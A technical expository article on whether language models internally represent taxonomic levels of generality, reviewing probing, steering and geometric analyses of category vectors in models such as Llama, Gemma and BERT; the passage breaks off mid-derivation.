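# Whether language models internally represent taxonomic levels of what they know

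## What it would mean for a model to represent levels of generality

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. In training it learns many facts, most of which can be stated at more than one level of generality. A sparrow is also a bird and an animal, and an event of 14 July 1789 is also an event of the eighteenth century. People move easily between these levels and tend to use a more general one when they are unsure of the specifics. Whether language models have anything inside them that corresponds to these levels is a question for interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they compute their outputs.

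Leping is a Chinese town little known outside the country. A model asked where it is could correctly name a city (Jingdezhen, which administers the town), a country (China), a region (Eastern Asia) or a continent (Asia). The more specific answers are more useful but easier to get wrong. If the model's training data mentions Leping only a few times, the model might have good evidence for the continent but little for the country.

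The Leping example comes from an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) tried to read the location of places off the model's internal vectors. For Leping, which is in China, the method returned India as the country, Eastern Asia as the region and Asia as the continent. The experiment kept only items that the model answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, so Llama could presumably pick China from a list, and the error lay in the reading of its vectors. The result therefore doesn't show that the model knew the continent but not the country. The method also fits a separate map for each step up the hierarchy, so it could return both India and Eastern Asia even though India is not in Eastern Asia.

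### Taxonomies and their levels

The psychology paper *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) defines a taxonomy by class inclusion, which means that every category except the topmost lies entirely inside one other category and makes up only part of it. The more a category includes, the higher its level of abstraction. In a pair such as *animal* and *dog*, linguists call the more general word the hypernym and the more specific one the hyponym. The categories above a given one are its ancestors, and the nearest of them is its parent.

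Many studies of language models take their taxonomy from WordNet, a database of English that a group at Princeton began in 1985. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) explains that each entry represents a meaning rather than a word and consists of a set of synonyms, or synset, such as {board, plank}. Labelled pointers connect the synsets. One meaning is a hyponym of another if native speakers accept a sentence of the form "An x is a (kind of) y". The relation runs one way and carries through several steps. For example, WordNet connects *canary* to *animal* through *finch*, *passerine*, *bird* and *vertebrate*, so a canary is an animal.

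Two features of WordNet complicate its use in testing models. First, a category can have more than one parent (a piano is both a musical instrument and a piece of furniture), so the hierarchy is not strictly a tree. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) uses WordNet as its working definition of hierarchy, but first converts it to a tree by choosing the parents that place each word as deep below the root as possible. Second, depth depends on how finely specialists have divided a subject. The chain from *Shetland pony* to *entity* has eleven levels, most of them technical, such as *odd-toed ungulate*, while the hierarchy of persons is only about three or four levels deep. Moving up three steps therefore doesn't add the same amount of generality everywhere, which makes the number of steps an imperfect standard for judging whether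 a model represents "level" correctly.

Rosch's team studied such levels in people by asking 200 students to list the attributes of objects from nine taxonomies, each with three levels, such as *furniture*, *chair* and *kitchen chair*. Chairs have many attributes in common and pieces of furniture have few, while kitchen chairs share most of theirs with other chairs. The team called the middle level the basic level, and found that people categorize objects at this level first and that children learn its names earliest. They explained this by cue validity, the probability that something belongs to a category given some attribute (how likely a thing is to be a chair, given that it has a back and a seat). They summed this over all the attributes of a category, and the sum is highest at the basic level. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) later found that experts name and categorize things in their own field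 as readily at the more specific level as at the basic one. So the level a person favours depends on how much that person knows, as well as on which attributes objects share.

In artificial intelligence, Jerry Hobbs's 1985 paper *Granularity* formalized a related idea. Two things count as the same if they don't differ in any property that matters for the task at hand. For example, Leping and Tokyo count as the same place if only continents matter, but not if countries matter too. Granularity, meaning the level of detail of an answer, applies equally to dates and quantities, where there are no natural "kinds" to arrange.

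### "Kind of" and "part of"

The chain Leping, China, Asia looks like the chain canary, bird, animal, but its members are related differently. A canary is a kind of bird, while Leping is a part of China. Linguists call this part-whole relation meronymy.

Members of a category inherit its properties, so if birds have beaks, canaries have beaks. This does not always hold for places within a larger place. China has more than a billion inhabitants, but Leping, which is in China, does not. Nor is a part of a part always called a part of the whole. A handle is part of a door and a door is part of a house, yet it sounds odd to call the handle part of the house. Miller and colleagues report an analysis that splits "part of" into six relations, with examples including branch and tree, tree and forest, and Princeton and New Jersey. Location does carry over from one level to the next, since a town in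 China is always in Asia. "Leping is in Asia" therefore follows from "Leping is in China", just as "it is a bird" follows from "it is a canary", and this kind of inference is what matters for questions about certainty.

Proper names bring in another relation. In "Berlin is a city", Berlin is one particular city rather than a kind of city. Early versions of WordNet did not make this distinction. In 2006 Miller and Hristea reported in *WordNet Nouns* that they had gone through 24,073 synsets by hand and marked 7,671 of them as instances, including continents and cities such as Leping.

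Experiments on models often don't distinguish between these relations. Sakata and colleagues place Tokyo under Japan (part of), dolphins under Cetacea (kind of) and Lionel Messi under *soccer player* (instance of), and treat all three as child-to-parent links. Rosch and colleagues, by contrast, excluded categories such as parts of the body from their materials. A result about places may well not hold for kinds of animal, so it helps to check which relation an experiment used before generalizing from it.

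### Where to look inside a model

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a vector, which is a list of numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer. The vectors at the intermediate layers are the hidden states. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers. The hidden state at "Leping" depends on the words before it, so it can differ between a question about geography and one about football.

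At the end the model has to turn a hidden state into a prediction. Every token *w* in its vocabulary has a fixed vector *u*(*w*), the unembedding vector, and the model scores *w* as the next token by taking the inner product with the final hidden state *h*:

score(*w*) = *h* · *u*(*w*)

A token with a higher score is more probable. Unembedding vectors are the same for every prompt, so their geometry can show how a model arranges *dog* and *animal* in general, but not how it processes a particular question about Leping. A name made up of several tokens has no unembedding vector of its own.

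A linear probe is a simple classifier or linear map trained to read a property off a model's hidden states. To build a probe for countries, researchers collect the hidden states of many towns, label each with its country, fit the probe to those labels, and measure its accuracy on towns left out of training. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that the property need not be a category, which matters here because abstraction level is a matter of degree. It also notes that the map can run in reverse, from the property to the hidden state. Sparse autoencoders, another tool for examining hidden states, are trained without labels and rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few learned features.

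Steering goes further and changes the hidden state. One adds a vector to it and watches whether the output shifts as predicted. In the experiments of Sakata and colleagues, moving Paris from France to Germany means taking the prompt "Paris is part of" and changing the hidden state *h* of "Paris" at every layer:

*h* ← *h* + β‖*h*‖ (*v*(Germany) − *v*(France))

Here *v*(Germany) and *v*(France) are the directions found for "part of Germany" and "part of France", ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*, and β is a small constant that sets the strength of the edit. The edit counts as a success if the model then gives Germany a higher probability than France. This is a fairly weak test, because Germany need not become the top answer. When the same team checked the full ranking in Llama 3.1 8B, the intended parent came first in 31% of edited cases, up from 1% before the edit.

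### Information that can be decoded and information the model uses

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in hidden states. They add that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from its presence.

The input to a deterministic model fixes all its later hidden states. *Before the Choice* (2026) concludes that a probe therefore cannot show that a hidden state contains new information; it can show at most how the model has organized information already in the input. A powerful enough probe could also learn to associate the letters L-e-p-i-n-g with China without using the model's own knowledge. Using simple probes and testing them on towns they did not see in training reduces this risk, but simplicity alone does not remove it.

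The other difficulty is that a model may contain information that doesn't affect its output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) devised a test for this in *Amnesic Probing* and applied it to BERT, an earlier Google language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property from BERT's hidden states, then removed the directions the probe used. They repeated this with new probes until none did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they used BERT to predict words from the altered hidden states. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

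For detailed parts of speech, where the probe was right 89.5% of the time, the deletion cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 12%, while random deletion cut it only to 56%, so BERT was using that information. A probe could also tell whether a word began a phrase, with 85% accuracy against 59% for guessing, yet deleting this information left word prediction at 94%. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe could identify a property and how much deleting it reduced BERT's accuracy. However, they deleted the information only at the end of the network, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the target word, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase boundaries did lower accuracy by about a point.

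The same gap appears with taxonomies. In Qwen3 14B, Sakata and colleagues could read off the correct parent of an organism in 80% of cases, but steering along the directions they had found succeeded in only 12%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 75% and 53%. The 80% alone is therefore not evidence that Qwen uses the parent category, though it may use the information in some form that these directions miss.

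### Four questions

"Does the model represent levels of generality?" is really several questions, and different experiments bear on different ones:

1. Membership: does the model encode that a thing belongs to a category?
2. Order: does it encode which category lies above which?
3. Level: does it encode how general a category is, as a variable in its own right?
4. Certainty: does it hold a separate degree of certainty at each level?

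A model can represent that something belongs to two categories without representing that one category contains the other. Suppose a probe finds both "in China" and "in Asia" in the hidden state for Leping. The model may have learned these as two unrelated facts, from texts that mentioned one or the other. Testing this requires changing the first and checking whether the second changes too. If an edit moves Leping to France and the model still places it in Asia, the two facts were not connected in the model.

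Psychologists have debated whether people store a general fact once, with the category, or again for each member. Miller and colleagues describe experiments from 1969 in which Allan Collins and Ross Quillian found that people confirm "A canary can sing" faster than "A canary can fly", and take longest to confirm "A canary has skin". Collins and Quillian inferred that people store skin with *animal* and have to move up the hierarchy to reach it. Critics replied that people also confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that an ostrich is, although both are one level below *bird*. Miller kept the hierarchy, suggesting that reaction times reflect how people use words rather than how meanings connect. The question remained unsettled, and a correct answer from a language model is similarly ambiguous, because the model could have inherited the fact from the category or stored it separately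 for that case.

A model could also represent which of two concepts is more general without representing the level of either. It could learn pair by pair that China is in Asia and that dogs are animals, without a common scale that places China and France at one level and Asia and Europe at a higher one. Evidence that a model represents levels would be a direction or feature that tracks level across many unrelated branches, even after controlling for simpler properties that might vary with level, such as word frequency.

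A model could represent that a continent is broader than a country without having a separate degree of certainty for each level. Its only internal signal about Leping might be roughly how familiar the name is, in which case it would assign the same certainty to Leping being in Asia as to its being in China. A model with separate degrees of certainty would assign near-certainty to Asia, less to China and little to Jingdezhen.

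Even that pattern can be interpreted in two ways. Suppose a model gives China a probability of 0.5, Vietnam 0.2, Japan 0.15 and India 0.1. These add up to 0.95 for Asia, but the model need not represent a probability for Asia itself. Only an experiment can show whether its answer to a direct question about the continent would match the sum. Entailment monotonicity, a rule of logic, requires only that Asia be at least as probable as China. A model could satisfy this rule at every level without a variable for level, if training had taught it separately how often it gets countries right and how often it gets continents right.

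## Category structure in the geometry of word vectors

The simplest place to look for categories is among a model's unembedding vectors, which do not vary with the prompt. Differences between these vectors can carry meaning. For example, the step from *man* to *woman* is roughly the same as the step from *king* to *queen*. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models encode concepts as directions like this one. It suits contrasts between paired words, but not a category like "animal", because no list of word pairs differs only in whether the words are about animals. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the hypothesis to categories and derives how a category's vector should relate to its parent's.

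### Concepts as vectors

Park and colleagues require that adding a vector *v*(animal) to a model's final hidden state make the next word more likely to be an animal and change nothing else. If the model is completing the phrase "I have a", for example, the relative odds of *robin* and *trout* must stay the same, as must those of an English word and its French translation. A vector that also favoured robins over trout would be a mixture of "animal" and "bird".

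This requirement already determines most of the geometry. Adding *v* to the hidden state changes the score of each word by the inner product of *v* with that word's vector. The odds between two words depend only on the difference between their scores. To leave the odds between any two animals alone, *v*(animal) must therefore have the same inner product with every animal word, and by the same argument it must have a single value for all other words. With a suitable choice of origin that second value is zero:

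*v*(animal) · *g*(*w*) = *b* if *w* is an animal word, and 0 otherwise

Here *b* is a positive constant and *g*(*w*) is an adjusted version of the unembedding vector *u*(*w*). Because *b* is constant, *cat* and *dog* count equally as animals. The constant also gives *v*(animal) a length as well as a direction, so it makes sense to add and subtract the vectors of different concepts.

The adjustment matters because angles between raw unembedding vectors are arbitrary. One could stretch all of them in some direction, shrink the hidden states to compensate, and get a model with identical predictions and different angles. To say that two concepts are at right angles, one needs a reason to prefer one set of coordinates. Park and colleagues want coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to, are orthogonal. They estimate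 these by whitening:

*g*(*w*) = Σ^(−1/2) (*u*(*w*) − *ū*)

where *ū* is the average unembedding vector and Σ is the covariance matrix over the whole vocabulary. After whitening, the vocabulary varies equally in all directions and no two coordinates are correlated. The results depend on this step. When Park and colleagues only centred the vectors and did not whiten them, the right angles they had predicted did not appear.

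### A parent plus a refinement

Now take the difference *v*(bird) − *v*(animal). Its inner product is zero with every word that isn't an animal, negative with animals other than birds, and higher with birds. Adding it to a hidden state therefore favours birds over other animals and leaves the scores of all other words alone. It is the vector for "a bird rather than some other animal", which is a contrast that *v*(animal) must not affect. In the whitened coordinates this means that the two are orthogonal:

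*v*(animal) ⊥ *v*(bird) − *v*(animal)

So the vector for *bird* equals the vector for *animal* plus a refinement orthogonal to it. By the same reasoning, *v*(animal) is orthogonal to *v*(fish) − *v*(bird), and each further refinement down a branch is orthogonal to the one above it.

A small example in three dimensions satisfies all these conditions. Let *v*(animal) = (1, 0, 0), *v*(bird) = (1, 1, 0) and *v*(fish) = (1, 0, 1), and let four words have the following vectors:

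| Word | *g*(word) | Inner product with *v*(animal) | With *v*(bird) | With *v*(fish) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| trout | (1, −1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| dog | (1, −1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| oak | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The refinement for *bird* is (0, 1, 0) and the one for *fish* is (0, 0, 1), both at right angles to (1, 0, 0). Adding *v*(animal) to a hidden state raises the scores of *robin*, *trout* and *dog* by 1 each. This multiplies the odds of each animal against *oak* by about 2.7 but doesn't change the odds between animals. Adding *v*(fish) − *v*(bird) raises the score of *trout* by 2, lowers that of *robin* by 2, and doesn't change the scores of *dog* or *oak*. The vectors for *bird* and *fish* have a cosine of 0.5 because they share the animal component.

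Park and colleagues represent a set of alternatives, such as {bird, fish, mammal}, as the polytope whose corners are the members' vectors, in this case a triangle. If the model can assign any combination of probabilities to the alternatives, the polytope must be a simplex, which generalizes the triangle and tetrahedron to any number of dimensions. The triangle of animal kinds should also be perpendicular to *v*(animal).

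### The tests on WordNet

To check whether a real model matches this ideal one, Park and colleagues took 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets from WordNet. For each synset, they collected the tokens that name the category or anything below it and looked up those tokens' whitened vectors in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google with about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 numbers per vector. They then estimated each category's vector by linear discriminant analysis, which here finds a direction along which the members have a high average and differ little from one another.

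To test whether such vectors exist, they fitted each one to 70% of a category's words and projected the other 30% onto it. The theory implies that the projection should be 1 for members and 0 for other words. For most categories, the projections were close to 1 for held-out members and close to 0 for random words. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens and repeated the procedure, the projections of held-out members were also about 0.

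Park and colleagues also measured how adding a category contrast to a hidden state changes the scores. Adding the contrast from *plant* to *animal* raised the scores of animals relative to plants by 5.1 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The scores of reptiles relative to mammals changed by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so the odds for a typical pair of one mammal and one reptile shifted by a factor of about three in one direction or the other. The contrast therefore isolates its target on average, but not for individual words. They also used vectors fitted to all of the words, including the ones they tested.

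In the third comparison, categories close together in WordNet, including siblings such as *mammal* and *bird*, tended to have similar vectors. Shuffling removed the similarity between siblings but not that between parents and children.

Finally, they computed the cosine between each parent's vector and the child's refinement. It was close to zero throughout the noun hierarchy, as the theory implies. The results were similar for verbs, and for nouns in Meta's LLaMA-3 8B.

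### Whether random categories would look the same

In a space with 2,048 dimensions, almost any two vectors are nearly at right angles. The cosine between random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√2048, or about 0.02. Whitening brings real word vectors closer to this condition by removing the correlations between coordinates. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argued that these near-right angles account for Park's results. They applied the same method to categories made of random words, and to emotions with opposite meanings, and found the same right angles and polytopes. In the abstract, they describe both findings as "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

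This seems right for the polytopes. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and any four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such coincidences almost never happen. The triangle formed by the vectors for *bird*, *fish* and *mammal* is therefore no evidence about how the model treats animals. Park replied that the contribution was instead to give the vectors a length, which implies that the words in each category should cluster at that category's corner. He added that in practice the words scatter somewhat around the corners.

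Park also responded to the example of opposite emotions. The critics had plotted words for joy without estimating a vector for joy. When he estimated vectors for both joy and sadness from their word lists, the cosine between the vectors was 0.22, about ten times the standard deviation for random directions. One would expect a positive cosine for two concepts that share the parent *emotion*.

Park conceded that the first version of the paper had lacked adequate baselines, and the team added several. One replaces the true parent with a random category. The cosine between the "parent" and the "refinement" is then far from zero, which Park took to show that high dimension alone doesn't produce the right angles. This is weaker evidence than it looks. If *a* and *p* are unrelated vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, the cosine between *p* and *a* − *p* is −0.71, because *a* −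 *p* contains −*p*. The baseline therefore shows only that a child shares something with its true parent that it doesn't share with a random category.

Shuffling the vectors among the tokens is a better control. A "child" category might then stand for {dog, sandwich, running} and its "parent" for {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond}. The child's words are still a subset of the parent's, but the grouping no longer has any meaning. Even so, the right angles remained. Park and colleagues explain why in an appendix, using plain averages in place of their estimated vectors. Take *n* words for the child and *N* for the parent, all with random vectors of squared length *D* at right angles to one another. If *c* and *p* are the averages for child and parent, then

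*c* · *p* = *D*/*N* and *p* · *p* = *D*/*N*, so (*c* − *p*) · *p* = 0

Set inclusion is enough to produce the result, with no help from the meaning of the words.

To get around this, the team estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosine moved to about −0.2 with the shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with the real ones. The same arithmetic explains the shift. The inner product *c* · *p* is still *D*/*N* on average, but *p* · *p* rises to *D*/(0.7*N*) because an average over fewer random vectors is longer. Real animal words share a large component, so their average is nearly the same whichever 70% is used.

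The split therefore rules out the idea that the vectors are no better than random. It does so by detecting that members of a category resemble one another, which the held-out words had already shown. It is weaker evidence on whether the model encodes hierarchy through right angles. If category vectors are averages, the parent's vector is the weighted average of its children's vectors, so the refinements (each child's vector minus the parent's) sum to zero under the same weights. Their inner products with the parent must then also sum to zero under those weights, for any grouping of any words. Park's vectors are similar to averages, though not exact ones, so their cosines should scatter around zero in any case, and only a narrow scatter would be informative.

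The evidence that survives is for membership, the first of the four questions. Gemma's vectors for the members of a WordNet category share a component that generalizes to new members, and the vectors of sibling categories resemble each other more than shuffled ones do. The evidence about order is much weaker, because the right angles follow mostly from the nesting of the word lists, which WordNet supplied.

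### Co-occurrence as the source of the geometry

Nava and Wyart start from the texts that models learn from. Words that are close in WordNet tend to appear near each other, as *tree* does with *plant*. They measured this on the English Wikipedia of November 2023. If *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur together within 16 words, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are the probabilities of each word, their statistic is

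*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

The co-occurrence measure is zero if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and it is at most 2. On average, it fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps *d* between the words in the taxonomy. The fitted curve is *f*(*d*) = 1.967 · *e*^(−1.235*d*), which gives 0.57 for a parent and child, 0.17 for siblings and 0.05 for words three steps apart.

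Word2vec, a method introduced in 2013, learns a vector for each word from the words around it. The inner products of these vectors approximate the matrix *M*, so the main axes along which the vectors vary are the eigenvectors of *M*. Each eigenvector gives every word a number, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the variation lies along it. To find the eigenvectors, Nava and Wyart assume a taxonomy in which every category has exactly two children, down to a depth *L*, and in which *M*ᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between *i* and *j*.

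Their first theorem describes the form of the eigenvectors. Each can be chosen to be one of two kinds:

- a depth pattern, *v* = Σ *c*_ℓ φ_ℓ, where φ_ℓ has the same value for all words at depth ℓ and is zero elsewhere
- a split pattern at some category *u*, *v* = Σ *a*_r ψ_(u,r), where ψ_(u,r) is positive for the words *r* steps below *u* on one side, negative for those on the other side, and zero elsewhere

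The proof uses symmetry. Swapping the two branches below a category does not change any distances, so *M* cannot mix a pattern that is the same on both branches with one that has opposite signs on them.

The second theorem puts the patterns in order, on the assumption that *f* is positive and strictly decreasing. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a depth pattern whose coefficients *c*_ℓ are all positive. For splits, let λ(*h*) be the largest eigenvalue of a split at the top of a subtree of height *h*. Then

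λ(*L*) ≥ λ(*L* − 1) ≥ … ≥ λ(1)

and the coefficients *a*_r of these leading splits are all positive, so that everything on one side of the split has the same sign. The broadest division of the taxonomy therefore accounts for more of the variation than the finer ones.

For example, *organism* might have the children *plant* and *animal*, with *flower* and *tree* under *plant* and *bird* and *fish* under *animal*. Putting the fitted curve into the formulas gives the eigenvalues 3.47, 2.71, 1.80, 1.80, 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06. The eigenvector for 3.47 is positive for all seven words. The one for 2.71 separates everything under *plant* from everything under *animal*. The two for 1.80 separate *flower* from *tree* and *bird* from *fish*, and since their eigenvalues are equal, any mixture of the two is also an eigenvector.

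Nava and Wyart tested the theory on subtrees of 15 words, sampling up to 5,000 of them under each of 21 categories. They took the top *k* eigenvectors of the theoretical matrix and of the actual word vectors, and measured how much the spaces spanned by the two sets overlap. Comparing spaces instead of individual eigenvectors avoids the problem of mixtures. For both word2vec vectors and the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, the overlap was well above a baseline that shuffled the vectors among the words. It also exceeded a stricter baseline that shuffled the vectors only within each subtree, so the result depends on each word's place in the subtree, not only on which words the subtree contains.

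Nava and Wyart then built artificial vectors from the fitted curve alone and applied Park's test to them, including the 70% samples. The cosines between parents and refinements again clustered near zero, though with more spread than in Gemma. These vectors contain no information about sentences or next-word prediction, so Nava and Wyart conclude that the right angles need not come from any mechanism specific to hierarchy.

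This seems the best account of the geometry so far, and it fits with the finding that set inclusion accounts for much of the result in Park's test. A model computes its scores from the unembedding vectors, so a component that all animal words share will still affect its predictions, wherever that component came from. But the same geometry would appear in a model that had learned only which words occur together, so it cannot show that a model has learned what "is a kind of" means.

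Distance is also symmetric, so no single entry of *M* shows whether *bird* or *animal* is the more general term. Any information about order must come from the wider pattern of distances, and depth patterns are the natural place to look.

### A possible direction for level

Depth patterns give the same value to all words at the same depth, whichever branch they are on, so they are close to the variable in the third question, one for how general a concept is. The leading depth pattern is a poor candidate, however. In the seven-word example, its values are proportional to 1 for *organism*, 0.97 for *plant* and *animal*, and 0.59 for the four words at the bottom, so it barely distinguishes the top two levels. Its values are all positive, but by the Perron–Frobenius theorem this happens whenever all the entries of a symmetric matrix are positive, whether or not the words form a taxonomy.

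But a tree of depth *L* has *L* + 1 depth patterns, and the later ones are more likely to track taxonomic level. In the example, the next depth pattern has an eigenvalue of 1.73, and its values fall from general words to specific ones: 0.72 for *organism*, 0.05 for *plant* and *animal*, and −0.35 for *flower*, *tree*, *bird* and *fish*. Its eigenvalue is smaller than those of the patterns that separate *plant* from *animal*, *bird* from *fish*, and *flower* from *tree*, so the theory implies that word vectors vary less with level than with the main divisions of subject matter.

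Whether real models have such a direction is still open. Nava and Wyart measured how well whole groups of eigenvectors match and did not report results for the later depth patterns separately. They also analysed each subtree on its own, so their results don't show whether any one direction tracks level across unrelated branches. A depth pattern under *organism* might correspond to a different direction in Gemma's vectors than a depth pattern under *cognition*. The results also don't rule out an effect of word frequency, because the statistic *M* corrects for how common each word is but Gemma's vectors may not.

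The signal is also much weaker in the models' hidden states. Nava and Wyart gave single words such as "Animal" to Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and took the hidden states from the middle layer. These matched the theory better than the shuffled baselines did, but far less well than the unembedding vectors. This is only a rough indication, because the words had no context and Nava and Wyart did not try other layers. Park's method doesn't help with earlier layers, because its coordinates come from the unembedding vectors and apply only to the final layer.

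Park's category vectors get longer with each step down a branch if every refinement is at right angles to what came before. In the example with birds and fish, *v*(animal) has length 1 and *v*(bird) has length 1.41. But the average of a large set of random vectors is also shorter than the average of a small one, so a vector's length could reflect only the number of words in the category rather than its level.

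### Why broad categories come first in training

Large eigenvalues may also affect the order in which a model learns. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) studied this for models that predict the next word, rather than word2vec. They start from a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. Each entry records whether the word ever follows the context in the training data. They subtract the average of each column, then use singular value decomposition, which extends the idea of eigenvectors to rectangular tables, to write the table as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern has a singular value *s* that measures how much it contributes to the table.

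Zhao and Thrampoulidis's illustration uses sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The pattern with the largest singular value separates plants such as *apple* and *tulip* from animals such as *dog* and *shark*, and plant attributes from animal attributes. The next pattern separates mammals from other animals, but among plant attributes it contrasts growing roots with reproducing by pollen, so it has no single meaning. They recover cleaner categories by combining the signs of several patterns. One sign picks out animals, two pick out mammals, and three pick out cats and their relatives.

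To link singular values to learning speed, they use a solution that Andrew Saxe and colleagues derived in 2013 for simple networks with two linear layers. If *a* is the strength with which the network has learned a pattern, then during training

d*a*/d*t* = *k* · *a* · (*s* − *a*)

with *k* a constant. Starting from a small value, *a* grows exponentially at the rate *k* · *s* and then levels off at *s*. A pattern with twice the singular value takes off about twice as fast. In 2019 Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli used this approach in a theory of how neural networks acquire semantic categories. A broad distinction involves more words and more attributes than a fine one, so it tends to have a larger singular value, and the network learns it sooner.

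This gives a reason to expect that a partly trained model would tell plants from animals before it could tell birds from fish. But the derivation simplifies a good deal. It treats the vector of every context as freely adjustable, while in a real model all contexts share the same weights. It also assumes vectors with at least as many dimensions as there are words, while Gemma 2B has 2,048 dimensions for 256,000 tokens. The result on speed uses a squared error instead of the usual training loss. Finally, the theory is about patterns across a whole vocabulary, not how much a model learns about one rare name, so it doesn't imply that a model which has seen Leping only a few times will have learned its continent but not yet its country.

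### What fixed word vectors leave out

Most of these facts involve names that span several tokens. Sakata and colleagues point out that Park's method cannot handle such names, which excludes "Babe Ruth" as an instance of *baseball player*. Nava and Wyart also tested only single tokens, and they chose words with one clear meaning. Even when a name is a single token, its vector does not change with the question.

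The word vectors alone do not determine how certain a model is, because that also depends on the hidden state. In the three-dimensional example, a hidden state of (3, 0, 0) gives *robin*, *trout* and *dog* a score of 3 each and *oak* a score of 0. The model then gives each animal a probability of 33%, and the three together 98%. Changing the hidden state to (3, 2, 0) raises *robin* to 96% and the total for animals to 99%. The geometry therefore allows a model to be sure of the broad category but unsure of the narrow one, depending on the hidden state's component along the refinement.

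The geometry allows such states, but this does not show that they occur, and even a state like (3, 0, 0) would be ambiguous. After "I have a", a model might spread its probability over many animals because any of them could come next, rather than because it lacks some piece of knowledge. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the model's hidden states while it works on questions with known answers.

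Park and colleagues suggested that, because the vectors for *animal*, *mammal* and *bird* overlap heavily, methods for finding features inside a model should look for *animal* and the separate refinements that narrow it to *mammal* or *bird*. Researchers have since built sparse autoencoders based on this idea.

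## Probing and steering category relations in hidden layers

Hidden states are more useful than fixed word vectors for studying how a model uses a fact about Leping. Researchers began looking for hypernyms in hidden states around 2020, mostly in BERT.

### Hypernym probes on BERT

In an early test in 2020, Ettinger gave BERT sentences such as "a robin is a" with the next word missing, and examined only its predictions, not its hidden layers. BERT was good at filling in the category, according to *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information* (2023). So BERT associates *robin* with *bird*, but a model could learn that from often reading the two words together.

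In the same year, Ravichander and colleagues tested the hidden states. They joined the vectors of two words end to end and trained a small neural network to judge whether one word was a hypernym of the other. According to a review of the results in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), this probe was right more than 90% of the time if it had seen the more specific word in training, but less than 60% of the time, close to chance, if both words were new to it. A probe that has seen *robin* paired with *animal* can guess that *bird*, a similar word, will also fit, without any general test for hypernymy. Ravichander and colleagues concluded that the high scores did not show a systematic representation of hypernymy in BERT.

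Later probes tested whether the category relation is transitive. Lin and Ng (2022) found that when their probe accepted both "a robin is a bird" and "a bird is an animal", it also accepted "a robin is an animal" about 80% of the time. Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021), in *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, tried to rebuild the whole hierarchy by using a probe to score every ordered pair of concepts and then searching for the tree that best fitted the scores. Cao and colleagues object that both teams trained their probes on indirect pairs like *robin* and *animal* as well as direct ones, so the probes could have learned transitivity from the labels, regardless of what BERT represents.

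Another approach uses attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from one token into another. In *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs*, Regneri, Abdelhalim and Laue (2024) recorded 144 attention weights between two nouns in sentences such as "I like ravens and other animals". They compared these with sentences about "ravens and other people", where the second noun is as general as *animals*, and "ravens and other crows", where the two nouns are similar. A linear classifier distinguished the three types with 75% accuracy, against 33% for guessing. Regneri and colleagues concede that the classifier may have separated sensible sentences from absurd ones, but reply that it could also distinguish the two absurd types. However, those types differ in both how similar and how general the nouns are, so the result doesn't isolate abstraction.

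Cao and colleagues designed a stricter test. Their probe scores how well a relation *r* fits the words *w* and *v*, in that order:

score(*w*, *r*, *v*) = *e*(*w*)ᵀ *W*ᵣ *e*(*v*)

Here *e*(*w*) and *e*(*v*) are the words' hidden states and *W*ᵣ is a matrix that the probe learns for each relation. Swapping the words can change the score, so the probe can represent which is more general. The team trained the probe only on direct parents and children, tested it only on words absent from its training, and left out pairs from the same sentence. They also subtracted the score of an identical probe trained on random vectors. Hypernyms still occupied a fairly distinct region relative to a given word. The hidden states encoded the direction of the relation, and the fact that it carries through several steps, only moderately well. This is some evidence for order, the second of the four questions, but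 it doesn't show whether the models use the information.

### A map from child to parent

Sakata and colleagues tested whether category relations can be decoded from a model's hidden layers and whether the model uses them. They derived the step from a child category to its parent using the model's own computation instead of training a classifier on labels.

Consider the step from a town to its country, in a prompt that names the town and then the country. Let *s* be the hidden state at the last token of the town's name, taken from layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B. Let *o* be the average hidden state over the country's name in layer 21. With the rest of the prompt held fixed, the model computes *o* from *s*. Close to any particular *s*, a linear map approximates this computation:

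*o* ≈ *W* *s* + *b*

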